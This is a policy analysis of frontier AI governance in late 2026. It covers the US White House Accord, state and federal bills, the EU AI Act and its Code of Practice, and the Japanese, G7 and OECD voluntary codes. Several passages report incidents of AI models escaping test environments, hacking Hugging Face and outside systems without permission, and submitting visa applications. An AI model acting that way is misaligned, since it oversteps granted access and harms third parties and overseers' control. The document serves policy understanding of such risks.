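The administration's main answer to the incidents of 2026 was a public promise by the companies. On 29 September Trump hosted industry leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump prefers this name, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, are not among the six signatories.

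Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, each meant to catch failures in the one before:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
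2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The line about breaking into other systems was based on real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

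The Accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirement, though its signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

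The Accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

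A company can meet the first deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The minimum standards matter more, since an auditor needs something to audit against, but they are internal to each company. Unless the six companies adopt similar standards, a clean audit at one may mean something quite different from a clean audit at another. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. But if the largest developers write their own industry's standards with the government's approval, they are doing roughly what Vance told his audience in Paris to be suspicious of.

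A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, runs the government's side. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that it has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

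At its first official meeting, the force discussed no new laws or rules but commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report will cover cyberattacks, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". About a year earlier, Kratsios had called existential risk an ideological fixation. The administration has not retracted that, but it is now studying whether developers can control their models.

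The force also wants companies to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first action followed a case in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

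No new federal rule backs that warning, and a company that kept quiet might not break any federal law. But it would annoy a government that had taken two models off the market four months earlier, which probably worries a company more than a modest fine would. These commitments are legally voluntary, but companies are under more pressure to keep them than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### States, Congress and voters

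Many American politicians disagree with the White House, and some have passed state laws on frontier AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, the same month Trump issued his order against state regulation.

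SB 53 is milder than the Accord in one way, because it does not require companies to hire an outside auditor. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53, so if it includes its Accord promises in that framework, California could fine it for breaking them. The administration would then have helped create enforceable duties through the kind of state law it has been trying to remove. It is unclear whether any company will include its promises, since its lawyers will see the risk of fines.

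Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but it had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and backed by one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

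The November midterm elections improved the prospects of bills like these. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Foreign governments that want binding American rules therefore have more allies in Washington than they had a year ago, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

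Not all the companies argue for the administration's position abroad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that this "will require co-operation" between countries (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

### What Washington offers other countries

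The administration's alternative to global governance is exporting American technology. In July 2025, alongside the Action Plan, Trump ordered a programme to export complete AI packages, including chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications, so that foreign buyers would not have to assemble working systems themselves. CSIS notes that the order's objective is for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The United States therefore does want some common rules, but it expects them to spread through sales of American systems rather than by treaty.

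U.S. officials make this case in terms of sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the official account of Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, presents "real AI sovereignty" as what countries should pursue after rejecting global governance. He had earlier spoken at the UN of helping partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure.

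This offer is attractive to a country that cannot train its own frontier model, because it can keep its data at home, adapt the models to its language and skip years of catching up. But the June cut-off showed that a country may own the building and the data inside it and still depend on an American official's decision. It is hard to call that sovereignty unless the export contract also protects the buyer from a cut-off, which the sale of chips and models does not do by itself.

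The second offer is a place in the supply chain. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries home to the world's most advanced technology companies. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the early members. The group covers energy, critical minerals, manufacturing and hardware, and its aims include reliable supply chains and trustworthy systems. The National (2026) reported new initiatives to expand it in June 2026. Pax Silica, which leaves out China, shows that the administration is willing to build international groups. The administration prefers groups that it starts, with members it has chosen and a practical economic purpose.

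The United States will also sponsor multilateral texts on subjects it favors. It held the G20 presidency in 2026, and on 2 September the group issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The compact opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress, then covers factories and small businesses.

Surprisingly, the United States has also made a deal with China. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation had listed "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the main developments of the UN's high-level week.

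The deal fits the American position better than it first appears to, because two governments can warn each other about incidents without giving any authority to an international body. They also have a selfish reason to do so, since an AI agent that got into a rival's military or financial network could easily be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Still, an administration that thought severe AI risks were imaginary would have had no reason to make such a deal with its main competitor. Middle powers have a problem with a bilateral deal because it does not include them. Canberra would not learn of an incident like the one involving the Australian database through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

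### Whether "deregulatory" still fits

Four days before the Accord, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. Trump had said he would leave AI "exactly where it is". The administration's speeches are still deregulatory, but the measures that apply to American developers are more mixed.

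| Measure | What developers do | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Binding, with fines |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Keep foreign nationals from using them | Binding while they lasted; the models returned after 18 days |
| Federal review framework, August 2026 | Let the government review frontier models | Voluntary; terms unpublished |
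| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting system, planned in October 2026 | Warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | No new rule behind it |
| Three proposals in Congress, December 2026 | Submit to evaluations; accept that the government may block a dangerous model | Not law |

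The only standing, binding rule in the table comes from a state. The federal administration has removed a reporting duty without replacing it in law, and has tried to stop states from writing their own rules. On that evidence, the administration is still deregulatory. The Accord does not change this, because Trump chose it as an alternative to regulation.

But deregulation usually also means that the government interferes less, and on AI this administration interferes more than Biden's did. It reviews models under terms the public can't read, sets dates by which companies should hire auditors, and has shown that it will shut off a product it considers dangerous. The National made a similar point in June, writing that despite its commitment to deregulation, the White House "has not hesitated to take a regulatory approach" to Anthropic. The administration could answer that the export controls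 were a security measure, and that it always promised to be tough on security. That is partly fair, but nearly all the worst risks of frontier AI are security risks, so an exception for security can cover most of what other governments mean by AI safety regulation.

At the end of 2026, the United States has few federal rules for frontier AI and a lot of executive discretion. This discretion lets officials act within days, without having to guess in advance which ability will turn out to be dangerous, but it is less predictable for companies than a law. It may be worse for foreign governments than either strict rules or no rules, because they can't read the terms, have no right to be consulted and may find out that a model is unavailable only when everyone else does.

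## The European Union's binding law for frontier models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out in advance what a frontier developer must do, how much it can be fined and which court can overturn the fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and believes that democratic law should come before international agreement. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘When data moves, privacy rights travel with it’* (2026) quotes Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy and justice, as saying that Europe's standing in the world will depend on "how we govern AI within the EU". His reason was that Europe cannot control its technology unless its democracies can govern it.

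On this view, an elected parliament and the member governments settle the rules first, and alignment with other countries can build on them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the response to AI-assisted hacking in roughly this spirit. Her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* listed international partners alongside member states and AI companies among those the Commission had worked with. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, a month after the EU's own enforcement powers began. Canada or Japan would be aligning with a law they had no vote on, though, which is a drawback for them.

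### Which models the law covers

The Act covers general-purpose models and sorts them by the compute used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce language, images or video. The legal text in the Commission's *Article 51* sets a second threshold a hundred times higher. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most capable models.

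A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is weaker than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, potentially an efficient one like DeepSeek's R1, if it is as capable as the leading models. A Commission panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and specialists from the United States and China, can prompt a designation with a formal alert. The Commission must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

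The law applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A company does this when it first makes the model available there, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, so nearly every European firm that builds on an American model avoids them.

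### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give customers the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has five more duties. It must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model reaches 10²⁵ operations or the developer knows that it will. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report any serious incident "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs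 on from theft and misuse.

The developer can release a model without getting permission, as soon as it believes it has met its duties, and the AI Office can intervene afterwards. In this respect the EU's Act is less strict than Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act.

The duties are also vague. The law does not say which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days "undue delay" allows. The Commission had outside experts write a voluntary code to answer such questions.

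### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) wrote the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this chapter as the longest of the three and says it sets out processes for meeting the Act's duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security.

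A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it would accept. It examines at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's remaining risks are acceptable, and it normally has qualified outsiders test the model.

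The chapter is most specific about incident reporting. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the deadlines: a first report within two to 15 days (depending on severity), updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the problem. The company has to explain the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. It should also look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them.

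Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024. The main difference is that a regulator now reads the company's reasoning and can reject it.

| What the company signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others, including Cohere and IBM |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta |

The European Commission's list of signatories includes none of the best-known Chinese developers. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation and Europe was going the wrong way on AI. Meta and xAI must still obey the Act, and xAI has to find another way to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

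Signing the Code changes how a company proves compliance but not its duties. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. Other companies have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The text of Article 55 on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets a developer rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Only such a standard creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume the developer complies. CSET, however, writes that signatories to a code enjoy this presumption.

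Signing may also affect fines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. The Act only requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine. That should help a signatory that made an honest mistake, but it might well hurt one that ignored its commitments.

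### A worked example

Suppose a Toronto developer that has signed the whole Code plans to build a large language model and sell access to it in Europe.

1. On 1 March 2027 the company approves a training plan. The model will have 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and will learn from 25 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures together and then by six: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the threshold.
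2. The company now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, although training has not started. It could argue in the notification that the model will not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagreed, the systemic-risk duties would still apply from the moment the model reached 10²⁵ operations, a third of the way through training.
3. The company evaluates the model. Its testers find that the model can give a novice serious help in breaking into company networks.
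4. To reduce that risk, the company adds safeguards, repeats the tests and records both sets of results. By this stage it should already be protecting the model's weights and its data centre from thieves.
5. Before release it appoints a representative in the EU, completes its documentation and copyright policy, and publishes the summary of its training data. Under the Code, it also sends the AI Office its safety report.
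6. On 1 September European customers start paying for access. The servers are in Canada, but the model is now on the EU market.
7. On 10 October an agent that a customer built on the model breaks into a hospital's network. The first report is due by 25 October at the latest, and sooner if the harm is severe. If the company resolves the problem on 10 December, the final report is due by 8 February 2028.

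Suppose the company deliberately hides the hospital incident. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover was €20 billion, the cap is €600 million.

For a smaller developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the €15 million cap applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The two caps are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover it risks. This gives some support to Vance's complaint about small firms, although few of them train models above the threshold.

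These are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, show the company its preliminary findings, and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer facing the American export controls of June 2026 had no comparable published procedure.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

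The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office mostly worked with companies informally and treated signatories of the Code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU gained these powers just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described Europe's response as "silence", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

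On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reported that developers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of companies in the dozens. A company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer can be fined for that alone.

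On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

A month later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Without naming either company, Virkkunen said the AI Office was asking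 about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape.

The incidents under investigation may fall outside the Act. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption applies because the incidents happened during tests. If they are right, the Act may not cover a model that attacks a hospital during a developer's experiment, although it covers one that a customer uses for the same attack.

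The Commission has a reasonable counterargument. It reads the duty to assess systemic risk as covering risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before training. The strength of its case may also depend on whether the models involved were already available in Europe. In September the Commission would not say which versions were, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is.

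The AI Office is also short of staff. It employs 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, wants the existing staff to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

Touzet also expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". That period ends in early February 2027, and the AI Office has so far relied on requests for information, one of its mildest powers. In October the Commission was still drafting its procedure for fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the draft would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of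 ten years. The extra time suits a small office facing large companies, but a fine imposed years after an incident does little to make the next model safer.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Those duties had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, the day the enforcement powers began. The delays listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* do not include the duties for frontier models, and the amended text leaves the compute threshold and the fines unchanged.

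| Rule | Date it applies | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose and frontier models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties for most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Delayed |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |

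The practical case for the delay is that enforcing the rules on time would have meant punishing companies for failing to meet standards that did not exist. A company that sells hiring software, for example, needs technical standards to follow and a national authority to answer to, and many countries had neither ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the European Commission which office would be their single point of contact. The Commission justified the Omnibus by citing implementation problems that emerged in consultations during 2025.

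Critics can use the same facts to argue that the EU retreated. Governments missed their own deadline, and the EU responded by giving companies more time, so job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for protection. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Virkkunen opposed a delay and warned that it could undermine legal certainty. The Commission was already considering a "stop the clock" proposal, in a year when the Trump administration was attacking European regulation.

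American pressure is the weaker explanation, because the duties that fall most heavily on American frontier developers survived. If Washington had dictated the changes, it would probably have removed those duties first. Industry pressure is harder to rule out, since a delay helps any company that sells high-risk systems, including many European ones. But the missing authorities were a real problem, and the EU would have needed some delay even without lobbying, though perhaps not 16 months.

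### American objections and the EU's reply

Vance's complaints in Paris about cost and innovation apply to the AI Act as much as to the data protection law he criticised. The US administration also objected when the Commission approved the Code in August 2025. CCIA Europe, a lobby group that mostly represents large American companies, said the Code was still disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

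President Trump objects that European digital rules take money from US companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026 under a separate competition law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

The Commission replies that the law applies to any company that offers a model in Europe. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI once its models pass the threshold, and Virkkunen said the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission also argues that it has limited the burden, for example by exempting most companies that adapt existing models. These are good answers to the charge of discrimination. Most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American because American companies build most of the largest models.

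The complaint about cost has been harder to make since September 2026, because much of what six American companies, including Meta, promised under the White House Accord is also in the EU's Code. American officials can still object to European officials having the power to judge or recall an American product, and no change to the Code would satisfy that objection.

Trump's threat of retaliation may influence the Commission more than these arguments do. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute that hurts European carmakers. The Commission could reduce that risk by ordering a developer to fix its safeguards instead of fining it. Washington would have less to object to, and the order might do more for safety.

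## Japan, the G7 and the OECD: shared voluntary codes

Japan also wants frontier developers to follow common safety practices, but it doesn't think countries need a law like the EU's to achieve this. It argues that governments with very different laws can ask companies to follow the same voluntary code and report their practices in the same format. Each government can then decide how to use these reports. Officials in Brussels could compare them with what a developer has told the AI Office, while officials in Tokyo, who can't fine anyone under Japan's AI law, could use them to decide which companies need advice.

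The other part of the case is that the United States still agrees to voluntary texts it has negotiated with allies. A strict code that Washington opposed might reach fewer of the developers that matter than a weak one it accepted. Choosing the weak code is a reasonable bet if it changes what those developers do.

### The OECD AI Principles

The oldest of these codes is the OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the OECD AI Principles. Governments adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. It asks five things of anyone who develops or runs an AI system:

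1. The system should benefit people and the planet.
2. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge a result that harms them.
4. The system should be robust, secure and safe. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways.
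5. The organisations responsible for the system should answer for how it works.

Five more recommendations are that governments should invest in research, support the wider AI economy, make their rules work with those of other countries, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to keep it, but the OECD can't punish those that don't. The AI recommendation had 47 adherents by its 2024 revision, including every OECD member, the EU, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. China is not one of them, but in June 2019, under Japan's presidency, it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD's.

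The United States supported the Principles under the first Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology official, spoke in Paris in 2019 in support of the OECD's work. Seven years later, in New Delhi, he rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the Principles give no institution authority over an American company. But the White House has become more suspicious of the OECD since 2019, as its 2025 Action Plan showed.

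A non-binding text can still end up in law. EU lawmakers used most of the OECD's wording to define an AI system in the AI Act. This is good evidence for Japan's approach, though it is easier to agree on a definition than on how much risk a company may take.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The Principles cover every kind of AI, and governments wrote them before anyone had released a chatbot like ChatGPT. In 2023, Japan used its G7 presidency to start a more specific effort, the Hiroshima AI Process. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the process from the G7 summit in May to a framework that ministers adopted in December. The framework has guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it.

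The code lists 11 actions for developers. They should identify and reduce risks before and after release, look for misuse, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and protect the systems from theft. They should also help users recognise AI-generated content, support safety research and technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The code lets each jurisdiction carry out these actions in its own way, which is the simplest form of the coordination Japan favours.

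Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024. It had 69 countries and the EU in August 2026, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). That is more than a third of the UN's membership, but joining only means supporting the spirit of the Process. A separate community of 52 companies and organisations supports the group's work. The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026 and adopted an action plan, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

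### What companies report

The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in 2024 and launched it in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit. Participation is voluntary and open only to companies based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Principles. This rule excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

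The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. A company had to explain how it finds and tests for risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, and what it publishes about the systems' abilities and limits. The company also had to describe who is responsible for risk and incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does to spread the benefits of AI. The OECD publishes the answers.

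Nineteen organisations had reported by the start of May 2025. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. More than 50 organisations then pledged to use version 2.0, which the OECD launched in May 2026. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school, so the number of pledges is a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part. By 2 October 2026, the OECD had published 31 reports.

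Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports from the first round, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the framework. They found the reports useful, mainly to the companies that wrote them. Writing a report made a company work out who was responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. Customers choosing between suppliers could also learn something from the answers.

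Comparing the reports was much harder. They ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one mostly covered specific models. Some wrote as developers and others as businesses that use someone else's AI. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside documents, which a company can change or delete later.

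The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. A company could answer that it had a privacy policy without describing it. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described their attempts to make models misbehave but rarely gave an error rate or a test score. If two developers both report that they test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, a reader can't tell which one tests more thoroughly, or whether either found anything.

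Nobody checks the companies' answers either. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it and what they found. Companies have a motive to resist such changes, since easily compared reports may show that a competitor is more careful. When University of Tokyo researchers suggested scoring or ranking the reports, some of the companies they interviewed objected.

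Version 2.0 should make comparison easier. It is more structured, has separate questions for model developers and businesses that only use models, and covers AI agents. But it is still a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. Japanese companies have also been slow to use it. 春夏冬 counts seven Japanese reports among the 31, while nine of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues read were Japanese.

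### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan follows the same approach at home. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. Most of the Act concerns what the government will do. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to, and requires it to draft a national plan. The government must also write guidelines that reflect international norms, and through these the Hiroshima code can influence Japanese practice.

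Companies have two main duties under Japan's AI law. They should try to use AI to improve their business, and they must cooperate with government measures. The first duty is unusual in an AI law and shows how worried Japan is about falling behind.

The Act has no penalties. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice doesn't break any specific rule, although Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply to it. The duty to cooperate gives officials a reason to ask a developer about an incident, but unlike the EU's AI Office, they can't force it to hand over documents.

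South Korea chose a law with more force. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, makes companies tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces. Companies whose systems affect areas such as health, hiring or credit must manage the risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have further safety duties, and big foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. Officials can investigate and order a company to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is negligible for an American frontier developer, so the power to investigate and order corrections matters more.

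### From Kananaskis to Evian

The G7 is the best test of Japan's claim that voluntary language keeps the United States involved, because G7 texts need American agreement. In June 2025, leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and issued a separate statement on AI, which is mostly about adoption (G7, 2025). They wanted governments and small firms to use more AI, and they discussed its demand for electricity and its benefits for poorer countries. They also planned to use the Hiroshima Process to build trust among small firms' customers, which is very different from its original purpose.

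At Kananaskis, G7 leaders also wrote of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI instead of the Hiroshima Process's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. That same month, the Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI testing institute. Nobody has published an account of who asked for the G7 change, though Washington is again the obvious candidate.

The G7 returned to severe risk under France's presidency in 2026. In the G7 (2026) declaration of 29 May, digital ministers recognised that criminals and others might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They kept the Kananaskis phrase and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. They also praised the revised Hiroshima reporting framework as a key platform for making companies' risk assessments more consistent. The United States accepted all of this but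 resisted more over energy. CP24 (2026) reported that AI's energy impact was a key sticking point and that the final text covered only energy consumption.

Leaders met at Evian less than three weeks later, from 15 to 17 June, just after the American export controls had taken two Anthropic models offline. They adopted nine statements, but none solely about AI. Frontier models got one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, and asked a group of financial cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate".

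The leaders went further over lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other AI companies. Macron said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026) that participants had agreed to build a platform on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finish the work in September. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

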